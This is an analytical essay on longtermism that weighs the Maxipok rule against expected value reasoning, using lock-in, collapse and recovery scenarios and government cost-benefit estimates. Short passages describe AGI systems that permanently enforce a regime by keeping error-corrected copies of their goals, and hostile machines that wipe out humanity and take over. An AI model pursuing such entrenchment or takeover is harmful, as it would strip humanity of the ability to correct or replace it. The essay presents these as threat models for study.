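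The table shows how low the rate must be for the research to do more good than the health programmes. The rates come from Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, and the last column shows how long the influence would take to halve at each rate.

| Assumptions | Highest yearly rate | Time for half the influence to fade |
|---|---:|---:|
| Humanity settles space | about 1 in 7,400 | about 5,100 years |
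| Humanity stays on Earth | about 1 in 83 million | about 58 million years |
| Humanity stays on Earth, with more optimistic assumptions | about 1 in 170 | about 115 years |

In the last row, the research raises the chance of survival by at least one in ten billion, and the future civilisation produces at least 100 times as much value as the Earth does today. Tarsney thinks 1 in 7,400 is towards the high end of the plausible rates, so the research probably has the higher expected value if humanity settles space. He thinks an Earthbound civilisation would probably face a higher rate than 1 in 83 million. If so, the health programmes would have the higher expected value on his cautious assumptions.

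Uncertainty about the model can make the research look far better. Suppose the space model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. If it is right, suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is no higher than one in a million, and a one-in-a-million chance that an average star can support 10²⁵ lives. The research is then more than 100 billion times as valuable as the health programmes. But this result depends on a combined probability of about one in a trillion, and many philosophers doubt that people should base decisions on such small probabilities.

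Although the example is about survival, Tarsney says the model also applies to better institutions and values, which might fade at a different rate. One reader of the forum post *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)* took the paper as a reason to worry slightly less about permanent bad governments. Another objected that a lock-in is persistent by definition, since the term means a state civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The first replied that they doubted whether an apparent lock-in would really be one.

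### How long past changes have lasted

History has many examples of path dependence, in which one event settles something that could easily have gone differently and is now hard to change. Beckstead mentions the QWERTY keyboard. The layout was convenient for typewriter manufacturers, and switching to another would now be difficult because so many people have learned it.

Beckstead's more important examples are the rise of Christianity and the writings of Karl Marx. Christian morality still influences the world, but its particular ideas might never have become part of a dominant religion. Beckstead therefore counts Paul's writing of his epistles as a trajectory change.

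Beckstead admits that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. The importance of drafting the US Constitution was easier to see at the time, but he thinks it would still have been hard to predict which measures would improve the future.

Some social practices have lasted longer than Christianity. Genetic evidence suggests that many Indian castes have rarely married outsiders for thousands of years. But people also abandon practices that once seemed entrenched. In eastern Japan, infanticide ended perhaps one life in three during the eighteenth century. Local governments then introduced subsidies for poor parents and made many women report their pregnancies. By 1850, a typical couple was raising four or five children.

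Even the longest-lasting examples are brief compared with the future that longtermists have in mind. If half of a reform's benefit disappears every 2,000 years, its total value is only about 2,900 times the benefit in its first year. People are also more likely to remember the religions and constitutions that survived than the many that didn't. Some changes have outlived their makers by many generations, but the case for effects lasting millions of years depends on future technology.

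### How a change could become permanent

Past institutions depended on people who forgot things, changed their minds and died. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that early societies could preserve information only by passing it from one generation to the next, which introduced errors. Writing helped, but preserves only a little of what a person knows. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could let people preserve entire minds.

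A world government could give an AGI the job of enforcing its constitution. The system could store exact copies of itself in many places and compare its current goals with those of the original. With digital error correction, the stored copies might remain accurate for millions or even billions of years. If nobody was powerful enough to overthrow the government, the constitution could last as long.

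Settling space could also make early decisions permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a group might be able to defend a star system against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to hit precise targets from light years away, while the defenders could shield themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy the resources the attacker wanted. The first groups to claim territory might therefore keep it for ever, unless they traded it away.

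Earlier events could affect who controls these technologies. In the article's example, a dictator secures power for ten years and uses that time to find ways to keep it for another 20. During those 20 years he acquires AGI, which makes his rule permanent. A regime may therefore affect the far future even if it will probably fall soon. Suppose a dictatorship does 1 unit of harm a year and has a 5 per cent chance of lasting a million years. The expected harm is about 50,000 units, even if it would otherwise fall within a decade.

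*Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds other possible causes of lock-in, including immortal rulers and people who permanently alter their own minds. Its author isn't very confident that they will happen, but thinks they are likely enough that steering them in better directions is very valuable.

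Even a low probability of permanence changes the earlier calculation. If a reform has a 1 per cent chance of lasting for a million years and will otherwise fade by 1 per cent a year, its expected value is about 10,100 units instead of 100. The permanent case would still account for half the expected value if its probability were about 1 in 10,000. To dismiss that case, a sceptic therefore has to be extremely confident that the reform will fade, not merely think it likely.

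### Could a lock-in end?

One commenter on Forethought's forum version of the article doubted that an AGI's values would stay fixed. The system would keep learning about the world, and new evidence could change its view of how to achieve its goals. Learning might even change the goals by altering the concepts in them. For example, a system designed to protect "persons" might reconsider who counts as a person after encountering new kinds of minds. The commenter also noted that rational agents sometimes choose actions at random, so an AGI dictator might eventually do something that let its subjects escape.

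Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise part of this problem. People's values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AGI's values worked the same way, new experiences might change them. An institution could prevent this by regularly checking its AI systems against stored originals. In an extreme case, it could ban any reasoning that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy. One reader thought this might stop technological progress too, since people often need to answer philosophical questions to use new technology safely.

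These objections make a permanent lock-in less likely, but a temporary one could still matter enormously. If random behaviour gives people a one-in-a-million chance of escape each year, the lock-in will last a million years on average. Its effects would fade as fast as the ordinary reform's only if the chance of escape were about 1 per cent a year.

Later changes in a society's values also don't necessarily erase earlier improvements. Tarsney gives the example of a society whose values are equally likely to become slightly better or slightly worse in each period. Improving them by one step today makes them, on average, one step better at every later time than they would otherwise have been, although nobody can predict how good they will be. The improvement would fade if societies tended to return to the same values wherever they started. It would also fade if their values could vary only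 within fixed limits, because after enough random changes the starting point would hardly matter.

### A rule about survival alone

Persistence scepticism wouldn't justify Maxipok even if it were true. If every dictatorship eventually collapses and leaves no lasting damage, preventing one does nothing for the far future. The view instead supports a narrower rule, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Max-PS, of maximising the probability that human-originating civilisation survives, whether or not humans do.

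The difference is greatest for AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ord made this the highest priority in *The Precipice*. But if hostile machines killed everyone and built their own civilisation, a civilisation that humans had started would still exist. The article therefore concludes that Max-PS would not lead people to work on alignment.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of this kind of AI takeover and a 1 per cent chance that a pandemic will end civilisation. A foundation can halve only one of these risks. Under Maxipok, it should halve the AI risk, which reduces existential risk by five percentage points instead of half a point. Under Max-PS, it should halve the pandemic risk, because reducing the AI risk wouldn't make civilisation any more likely to survive.

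This conclusion depends on whether the machines count as a surviving civilisation. Someone who thought the machines had no conscious experiences might consider their takeover a form of extinction, which would make alignment important again. Persistence sceptics who think they do count must also believe that the effects of the machines' original goals would eventually fade, leaving a future about as good as the one people would have created. That is hard to believe, because systems that can copy themselves exactly could preserve their goals.

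An AGI could enforce a slightly unfair constitution as easily as a tyrannical one, and the slightly unfair one might last longer because fewer people would want to overthrow it. This counts against Maxipok, whose defenders have to assume that terrible lock-ins would last while milder ones would fade.

More extreme scepticism doesn't support Maxipok either. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can justifiably believe that an action available today will have a significant positive influence a billion or more years from now. That includes preventing nuclear war or human extinction, because he thinks we can't tell whether the effects of doing so over such a long time would be good or bad. If he is right, effects that far ahead support neither Maxipok nor Max-PS.

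### Are most lock-ins existential catastrophes?

Defenders of Maxipok could accept that people may soon make permanent decisions, but argue that most of the bad ones would be existential catastrophes. In the email that Beckstead published, Bostrom noted that becoming permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" already counts as an existential catastrophe. The commenter who proposed the weaker form of Dichotomy thought that most harmful lock-ins fit this description and would leave less than 10 per cent of the future's value.

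The table tests this claim with rough figures. It assumes that the future would be worth 100 units without a lock-in and that value grows with the number of good lives.

| Lock-in | Value left | Below 10%? |
|---|---:|---|
| A permanent dictator neglects nearly everyone's interests | 5 | Yes |
| A world government bans settlement beyond the Earth | less than 1 | Yes |
| Everyone must have a biological body | 0.1 | Yes |
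| Groups that produce nothing of value get half of space | 50 | No |
| A strong world government makes life slightly worse | 95 | No |

Another forum reader gave the example of biological bodies. In it, future people try hard to give every sentient being a good life, but wrongly decide against living as digital minds. If the same resources could support 1,000 times as many equally happy digital minds, this decision would lose 99.9 per cent of the possible value. The reader was commenting on a post whose author wasn't utilitarian enough to accept that conclusion. For someone who shares that doubt, both this lock-in and the ban on leaving the Earth might preserve far more than 10 per cent of the possible value.

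The weaker Dichotomy is therefore most plausible for decisions that affect nearly all the universe's resources in the same way. It fits less well when people divide resources between groups, an exception the commenter accepted, or choose between decent forms of government. Bostrom also allowed that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the long-term future might change gradually with them.

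The result also depends on how good the future would be without a lock-in. If that future would be worth only 10 units out of a possible 100, as in MacAskill's rough estimate, a dictatorship worth 5 units would preserve half of its value, so it would no longer fall below the 10 per cent threshold.

Even if most possible lock-ins are existential catastrophes, the exceptions may account for more of the expected loss. Suppose nine lock-ins would each destroy 95 units of value, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening. A tenth lock-in, a flawed world government, would destroy only 5 units but has a 30 per cent chance. The expected loss is about 0.86 units from the nine catastrophes combined and 1.5 units from the flawed government.

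## Does the category draw attention away from disasters that humanity would survive?

A war or a pandemic can affect the far future without locking anything in, because the survivors may never rebuild what they lost. Longtermists have often paid less attention to such disasters than to extinction, partly because of a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He considered peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that killing the last 1 per cent makes a "very much greater" difference than killing the first 99, because it also prevents every later generation from existing.

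### Would the survivors recover?

Parfit's ranking is hard to dispute if the survivors recover. About eight billion people are alive today, and Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ for the number who could live in future if humanity never leaves the Earth. If a war killed 99 per cent of people but the survivors' descendants still reached that number, the deaths would equal less than a millionth of the lives to come. But if the war also lowered humanity's chance of having that future by one percentage point, the expected loss would rise by 10¹⁴ lives, more than 12,000 times the number killed.

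According to the forum summary *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden accept the ethics of Parfit's argument but object to its assumption that the population always returns to its old path after any disaster short of extinction. They suggest comparing disasters by the ratio of the percentage of future lives lost to the percentage of present lives lost. The ratio is 1 for extinction, and it is also 1 for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves every later generation a tenth smaller. The ratio is a fair guide to where money does the most good if the probability of a disaster a tenth as deadly is about ten times as easy to reduce.

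There is some reason to expect people to survive a collapse of civilization. Luisa Rodriguez (2020) points out in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* that people lived for thousands of years without modern technology, in many climates. Leftover supplies would also give survivors time to relearn how to live that way.

Rebuilding is less certain. *Population after a catastrophe* warns that survivors might face a changed climate and depleted fossil fuels, and that a slow recovery would be risky. A commenter doubted that the death of 90 per cent of people would return every region to preindustrial life. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, the forum user Arepo (2025) quotes MacAskill's estimate that humanity would have at least a 95 per cent chance of recovering from an extreme catastrophe with today's natural resources. MacAskill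 would put the chance below 90 per cent if people had already used up the easily reached fossil fuels.

If humanity has a 95 per cent chance of fully recovering from a war, and the future is worth nothing without full recovery, the war lowers the expected value of the future from 100 units to 95. That loss is far too small to meet Greaves's thresholds for an existential catastrophe, but a 10 per cent chance of such a war lowers expected value as much as a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction. If the chance of recovery fell to 90 per cent because people had burned the accessible fuel, the same war would reduce expected value by 10 units instead of 5.

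### Setbacks too small to call catastrophes

Arepo (2022) argues in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that there is no sharp line between disasters people can recover from and disasters they can't. In this argument, permanent stagnation matters mainly because it would keep humanity on Earth until something killed it. That makes stagnation one route to early extinction, but any event that makes early extinction slightly more likely is also a route to it.

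The word "recovery" obscures some of this, because writers use it to mean regaining industry, modern technology or a space programme. Arepo wants to know how likely a rebuilt civilisation would be to settle other stars. Even if survivors regained everything people have now, they would still have to get through the dangerous period that the present civilisation is still in.

Arepo also objects to the category of "global catastrophe". Bostrom and Milan Ćirković count a disaster as one if it causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic damage. Covid probably passed both thresholds, but Arepo isn't sure that longtermists treat it as a global catastrophe. A more serious objection is that sorting disasters by size assumes that larger ones have more predictable effects on the far future. That assumption is fairly safe for extinction, but nobody has shown that it holds when comparing 10,000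 deaths with 10 million.

In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, Arepo treats the future as a series of stages, from bare survival through industry to settlement of the stars. Each stage has some probability of leading to each of the others. In one rough example, civilisation has a 0.2 per cent chance of collapsing each year until it has settled other planets, and a collapse would reduce its chances of eventual success by 20 per cent. An economic depression that delayed progress by ten years would add about two percentage points to the risk of collapse, which would reduce the future's expected value by 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4 per cent. Arepo suggests that the 2008 financial crisis may have caused a delay of a couple of years. On the same assumptions, that would reduce expected value by about 0.08 per cent, nearly as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would.

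On these figures, a year's delay in Arepo's example loses 0.04 per cent of the future, because civilisation spends another year exposed to collapse. That is 400,000 times the loss in Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed, where a year's delay lost perhaps a billionth of the future.

The result depends on danger building up over time. If the danger comes from new weapons and pathogens, a depression might postpone their invention too, and the delay could do almost no harm. Arepo acknowledges that the yearly risk changes with technology and society, and offers the numbers as a very rough indication.

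### A harder second attempt

The 2025 essay explains why a rebuilt civilisation might do worse than the first. Arepo imagines people who live on the fruit of an enormous apple tree. They pick the lowest apples first, so if their society collapses, the next one needs longer ladders to get as much food. Fossil fuels, phosphorus and metal ores may likewise be harder for a rebuilt civilisation to obtain.

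Let r be the yearly risk of collapse and N the number of years civilisation must spend in danger before it is safe. The chance of getting through without a collapse is then

(1 − r)ᴺ.

In one of Arepo's more optimistic cases, r is 0.1 per cent and the dangerous period lasts 120 years. Humanity has survived 80 years since the first atomic bombs, so it has 40 to go and a 96 per cent chance of success. After a collapse, the next civilisation must start the period again, and scarcer resources make it last longer. The table's last column allows for further attempts, assuming that survivors always rebuild and that each collapse slows progress by the same factor again.

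| How many times slower progress becomes | Years in danger | Chance of success on the second attempt | Value lost, counting one attempt | Value lost, counting all later attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.4 | 170 | 84% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 480 | 62% | 36% | 32% |
| 16 | 1,920 | 15% | 85% | 85% |

Using rounded figures, Arepo estimates that the worst case is about 0.84 times as bad as extinction. Further attempts hardly help in that case, because the third civilisation would need more than 30,000 years of good luck. But if progress is only 1.4 times slower after each collapse, humanity could fail several times and still almost certainly succeed in the end. How bad a collapse is then depends almost entirely on whether survivors can keep rebuilding.

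Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and Arepo doubts that anyone can estimate the slowdown to within a factor of ten. Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested that ruins full of refined metal might make a second attempt easier. Arepo replies that the advantage would soon disappear. If people lose 5 per cent of the metal each time they recycle it, about half is gone after 13 rounds.

One commenter on the essay still thought extinction was the more important problem. Arepo replied with a rough estimate that assumed a 1 to 2 per cent yearly risk of a catastrophe that people survive, or about 20 to 35 per cent over two decades. If each such catastrophe cut the chance of lasting success by a tenth, the expected loss would be 2 to 3.5 per cent of the future's value. That is a large loss, but the assumed risk is 10 to 20 times the one in the table.

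### Does existential risk already include this?

A defender of Maxipok can accept most of Arepo's argument. A permanent collapse is an existential catastrophe, so a war that would leave a 5 per cent chance of one would raise existential risk by five percentage points. Preventing the war is therefore as valuable under Maxipok as in an expected value calculation. Even a financial crisis counts, to the extent that it makes a permanent failure more likely.

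Ord calls anything that increases existential risk in this way an existential risk factor. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley cite his estimates of a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century and a 0.1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. They add that the smaller figure understates the danger, because even a war that humanity survived would leave people more vulnerable to other threats.

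This reply doesn't cover every kind of damage. Shulman and Thornley mention that a nuclear war might also worsen the societies that go on to shape the future. If humanity had a 95 per cent chance of recovering but the recovered civilisation was worth 97 units instead of 100, the war would reduce expected value by another 2.85 units, and Maxipok would not count that loss.

Even when the definition includes indirect effects, people can overlook them. Few people expect climate change to kill everyone directly, but Shulman and Thornley argue that it could increase international conflict, push governments towards risky technological fixes and leave societies less able to cope with other disasters. Suppose warming raises the chance of a great-power war from 10 to 12 per cent, and one such war in ten ends in existential catastrophe. Warming then adds 0.2 percentage points to existential risk. But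 if someone lists risks by immediate cause, that increase will appear under war, and a reader may conclude that climate change hardly matters.

Cremer and Kemp think researchers have made this kind of mistake. They criticise publications, none of them peer-reviewed, that concluded that climate change is not an existential risk. They think researchers should ask how much warming raises the overall probability of extinction, given how vulnerable societies are and how they might respond, instead of adding up the predicted harms and asking whether the total would kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp consider Ord's treatment more moderate than Bostrom's, but they doubt that anyone understands the world well enough to separate direct risks from risk factors. The route from a hostile AI to human extinction also has many steps, yet people usually call AI a direct risk.

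Other evidence about practice is mixed. Ord estimates much lower existential risk from nuclear war and climate change than from AI and engineered pandemics, which Arepo takes as a sign that extinction dominates Ord's thinking. But the lower estimates could also reflect confidence that humanity would recover. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days* reports that many longtermists have moved on to dangers such as extreme concentration of power. Their concerns now extend beyond extinction, but more to permanent misrule than to wars and famines that people survive.

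The classification may also make little difference to what people do. During the 2025 debate week, jackva complained in *jackva's quick takes* that few projects predictably help with extinction but not with other risks, or the reverse. Work to prevent nuclear war, for instance, protects people whether the war would kill most of them or all of them. Where the two aims do diverge, as with nuclear war and climate change on Ord's figures, asking whether an event is existential is a poor guide, because people need to know how much the event adds to the total risk.

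### Whose idea of a loss?

Cremer and Kemp also object that any measure of lost potential depends on someone's view of which futures are good. Better accounting can't answer this objection. They expect most people to find it strange that Bostrom's definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as extinction.

Ord proposed that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level and only then discuss patiently what its potential is, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which risks to reduce without some idea of what they threaten. People may easily agree that extinction is a disaster, but those who care most about equality or virtue might not see a permanent loss of industry as one.

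Replacing the category with an expected value calculation doesn't avoid this objection, because someone still has to decide how much an Earthbound future is worth compared with a settled galaxy. The calculation is more flexible, since people can use their own values, but they will then get different answers. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results.

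Cremer and Kemp propose separating four subjects that the usual definitions mix together. Two are the ethical questions of whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are good. The other two are the scientific study of global catastrophes and of the ways humanity might die out. Separating them would help with some disagreements, because two people can estimate the chance that a war will kill five billion people without agreeing on whether future generations matter. It wouldn't tell them how to divide a budget between preventing wars and preventing pandemics. Cremer and Kemp also accept that people must sometimes consider the subjects together, for example when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its dangers.

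A similar complaint led to a forum debate about whether existential risk is a useless category. The critic imagined that medicine soon cures Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and heart disease and raises life expectancy to 95, but that technology then stops improving. In this scenario, eight billion people at a time live this way for a billion years, until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

Some readers replied that the example counts only against Bostrom's definition, which classes this future as an existential catastrophe. One preferred to reserve the term for a permanent fall in welfare or moral values to far below today's level, which would exclude the comfortable plateau. But he would also have included a permanent loss of the ability to leave the Earth, since that makes eventual extinction inevitable, so his definition would still cover some of what the critic wanted to exclude. Another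 reader defended the comparison with utopia, arguing that an event can be terrible in itself even if it is tiny relative to everything humanity might achieve.

The two sides also discussed an example from the mathematician Olle Häggström. A US president learns that someone in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity, and considers killing everyone in the country to stop him. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, that chance amounts to ten billion lives lost in expectation, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. Häggström pointed out that the attack would probably raise the risk from nuclear war by more than one in a million, so a president who considered indirect effects should reject it. But he didn't trust leaders to reason so carefully, and concluded that some acts are wrong however valuable the future they might protect. A reader who sympathised with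 the critic noted that the same problem arises with smaller stakes, as when people defend the bombing of Hiroshima by the number of lives it saved.

### What governments could pay for

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They rely on cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use to compare the cost of a policy with what citizens would pay for its benefits. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, whether or not the survivors recover.

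They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a 17 per cent risk of such a catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. If everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Their recommendations include vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off high alert and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion.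 Even if it all arrived at the end of the decade, it would be worth $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year. About 80 per cent of that would go to Americans alive in 2025.

Their best estimate is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the ratio rises above 20.

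The least certain number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000 of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the package would pay for itself only if it reduced the risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points. The case for the pandemic measures is firmer. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

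Longtermists might want governments to go further, but Shulman and Thornley think this would reduce existential risk only slightly more. Many of the best measures against existential risk already save enough present lives to pass the ordinary test. Each measure also leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 per cent. If safer research would halve the first probability and wastewater monitoring would halve the second, either measure alone would remove half a percentage point, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

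Someone who values the far future enough would still pay almost anything for that last quarter of a point. Shulman and Thornley reply that voters wouldn't, and that a government would lose their support if it cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk. They argue that longtermists should therefore ask for a policy that a democracy could keep.

Some projects would do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund these projects according to how much citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. An average of $5 from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could try to persuade citizens to pay more, and some evidence suggests this would work. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23 per cent of people at first agreed with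 Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when researchers asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

Cost-benefit analysis gives nuclear war a higher priority than a strongly longtermist policy would, because nuclear war is much more likely to kill billions of people than to end humanity's prospects. But cost-benefit analysis gives little weight to what the survivors could rebuild. Leaving coal in the ground so that a later civilisation could start again would save few lives now, and governments would do it for that reason only if today's citizens were willing to pay.

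## Is a simple rule more useful than an expected value calculation?

Given the correct probabilities and values, an expected value calculation sometimes shows that maxipok favours the worse action. But nobody has those numbers in real decisions, and people who try to calculate expected value make mistakes too. A crude rule like maxipok could still lead them to better choices than a bad calculation would.

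Bostrom made a similar point in the 2013 email to Beckstead complaining about weakening the principle. He wrote that each weakening makes the principle more likely to be correct, until only "maximize expected good" is left and the well-trained analytic philosopher can rest, "having achieved perfect sterility". He added that to get something fruitful, people have to look at the world as well as at their concepts.

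"Eat whatever is best for you" is harder to dispute than "eat more vegetables", but only the second is much help in deciding what to buy. Bostrom's reply doesn't establish that Maxipok has the right level of specificity, though. "Prevent asteroid impacts" is even easier to act on, but it is a worse guide to what matters. People also need the sterile principle of maximizing expected value to judge which of the fruitful principles to keep.

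### Judging a rule by its results

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt defended Maxipok along these lines after Forethought published its case against the rule in 2026. He objected that a heuristic cannot be false and should be compared with the alternatives. He and Ord had earlier proposed the expected value definition of existential catastrophe, so his defense is unlikely to come from hostility to expected value.

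Cotton-Barratt distinguished the maxipok heuristic from what he called strong maxipok, the claim that practically everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should adopt it as a guiding principle. He had argued against that claim. He roughly accepted that futures divide into very good and very bad ones, but thought other heuristics might be more effective. For example, a research group that tries to measure how much each project reduces existential risk might achieve less safety than one that simply hires careful scientists and earns governments' trust.

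The usefulness of a rule depends on how much value its mistakes lose as well as how often it is right. Suppose one method picks the best option in 95 decisions out of 100 but loses 5 units of value in each of the others. A second method is right in 70 decisions out of 100 but loses 0.1 units each time it is wrong. The first loses 0.25 units per decision on average and the second 0.03. If Maxipok fails rarely but badly, its success rate will make it look better than it is.

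Cotton-Barratt also objected that a single better action is enough to refute Forethought's precise version of the rule. He wasn't sure he would have accepted that version even when he broadly believed in Maxipok. People can know that a better action exists without knowing how to find it. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidelines for finding better actions, and some argument that people who followed them would do more good in expectation.

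It is reasonable to ask for evidence that a rule works, but nobody has provided any for Maxipok either. People trust rules such as "look both ways before crossing" because they can see what happens to those who ignore them. No one can check which rule produced the better future a million years from now, so both sides are judging rules without any record of their results.

### Why rivals might agree on the rule

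Another reader of Forethought's post thought coordination would be the main difficulty in moving beyond Maxipok. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. The reader worried that moving away from the rule would bring people closer to "pivotal acts", drastic steps by which one group settles the future for everyone.

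Suppose two rival powers are racing to develop a dangerous technology, and each is equally likely to win. Each values its own preferred future at 100 units, its rival's at 20 and extinction at 0. If the race were safe, each side could expect 60 units, the average of 100 and 20. A 20 per cent risk of extinction reduces this to 48, so making the race safe would gain each side 12 units. In a safe race, raising one side's chance of winning by ten percentage points would gain that side 8 units and reduce the other's expected value by 8.

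But they could also agree to share the future. If each side valued a shared future at 80 units, sharing would give each side 20 more units, compared with 12 for making the race safe. Coordination is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid fighting over whose values will prevail than to ignore the quality of the future altogether.

People can also agree on the rule more easily when the danger is extinction than when it is another existential catastrophe. A government might think its rival's permanent victory would destroy humanity's potential. Under Maxipok, it would then prefer a 45 per cent chance of winning and a 45 per cent chance of extinction to a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. Both sides could sincerely follow the rule and make the race more dangerous.

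Readers of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 paper had discussed a similar problem. One thought people should cooperate and settle for reducing existential risk, rather than quarrel as each pursued their own eucatastrophe. The reply was that focusing on risks might make people concentrate too much on fighting them directly, when it would be better to aim for a good intermediate state.

### What the calculation requires

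The same 2015 commenter called the expected value definition true by definition but said it needs to be translated before it has any practical meaning. By contrast, people with many different values can use the idea of lost potential. For example, a laboratory director who wants to help future generations wouldn't know where to start if told to "raise the expected value of the future," but she would if told to "make it less likely that a dangerous pathogen escapes."

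To compare the expected value of an action with that of doing nothing, she needs three numbers for each option: the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, the value of the future if humanity avoids one, and its value if humanity doesn't. If she ranks projects only by how much they reduce existential risk, she needs just two of these six numbers, the probabilities with and without the action.

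The extra numbers can easily change the answer. MacAskill has estimated the value of a surviving future at anywhere from less than 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent of the best possible. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. One project raises that chance by a percentage point, and another adds 0.05 units to the value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe. If a surviving future is worth 10 units out of 100, near the top of MacAskill's range, the first project adds 0.1 units of expected value and the second adds 0.04. If it is worth only 1 unit, near the bottom of his range, the first adds 0.01 and the second still adds 0.04, so the ranking reverses.

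Someone who follows Maxipok never has to estimate how good the future would be if humanity survives, but that still matters to which project is better. The rule also requires harder estimates than it seems to. To estimate the existential risk from nuclear war, people need the probability of a war and the probability that the damage would pass the threshold for an existential catastrophe. The second probability depends on how bad the war might be, how well survivors would cope and where the threshold lies. Once people have estimated both, they have done much of the work of calculating the expected loss.

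### Mistakes in the moral mathematics

Expected value calculations can be wrong by factors of hundreds or thousands. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that published estimates greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. For simplicity, he treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.

He begins with a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013. It assumed that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would be worth at least 10⁸ lives.

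Thorstad objects that this works only if the 10⁻⁸ reduction applies to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any point in the billion years. People today mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps a few nearby ones. At a constant level of risk, humanity would have at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries only if the risk were below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, around 100,000 times higher. In Thorstad's constant-risk model with a 20 per cent risk in every century, cutting this century's risk alone by 10⁻⁸ would save about 50 lives in expectation instead of 100 million.

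Thorstad next considers background risk, the danger that remains after people deal with one threat. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that humanity would otherwise stay at ten billion people for a million years. Thorstad points out that something else might kill everyone first. The table shows how his changes affect the result under one of their three estimates of biological risk.

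| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---:|
| Original estimate | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk cut in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk cut this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| Total risk of 1% per century, biological risk cut this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. Biosecurity looks like a better use of money than these charities under the original figure, but a much worse one under the figures in his last two rows.

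In a footnote, he identifies another problem. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the number of biological catastrophes and the number of lives at stake separately, then multiplied the results. But a riskier future should contain fewer lives. Suppose the world is equally likely to be safe, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and 1,000 units of future life at stake, or dangerous, with a 20 per cent risk and 10 units at stake. Multiplying the average risk of 11 per cent by the average stake of 505 units gives an expected loss of about 56 units. But the expected loss is 20 units in the safe world and 2 in the dangerous one, so the true figure is their average, 11.

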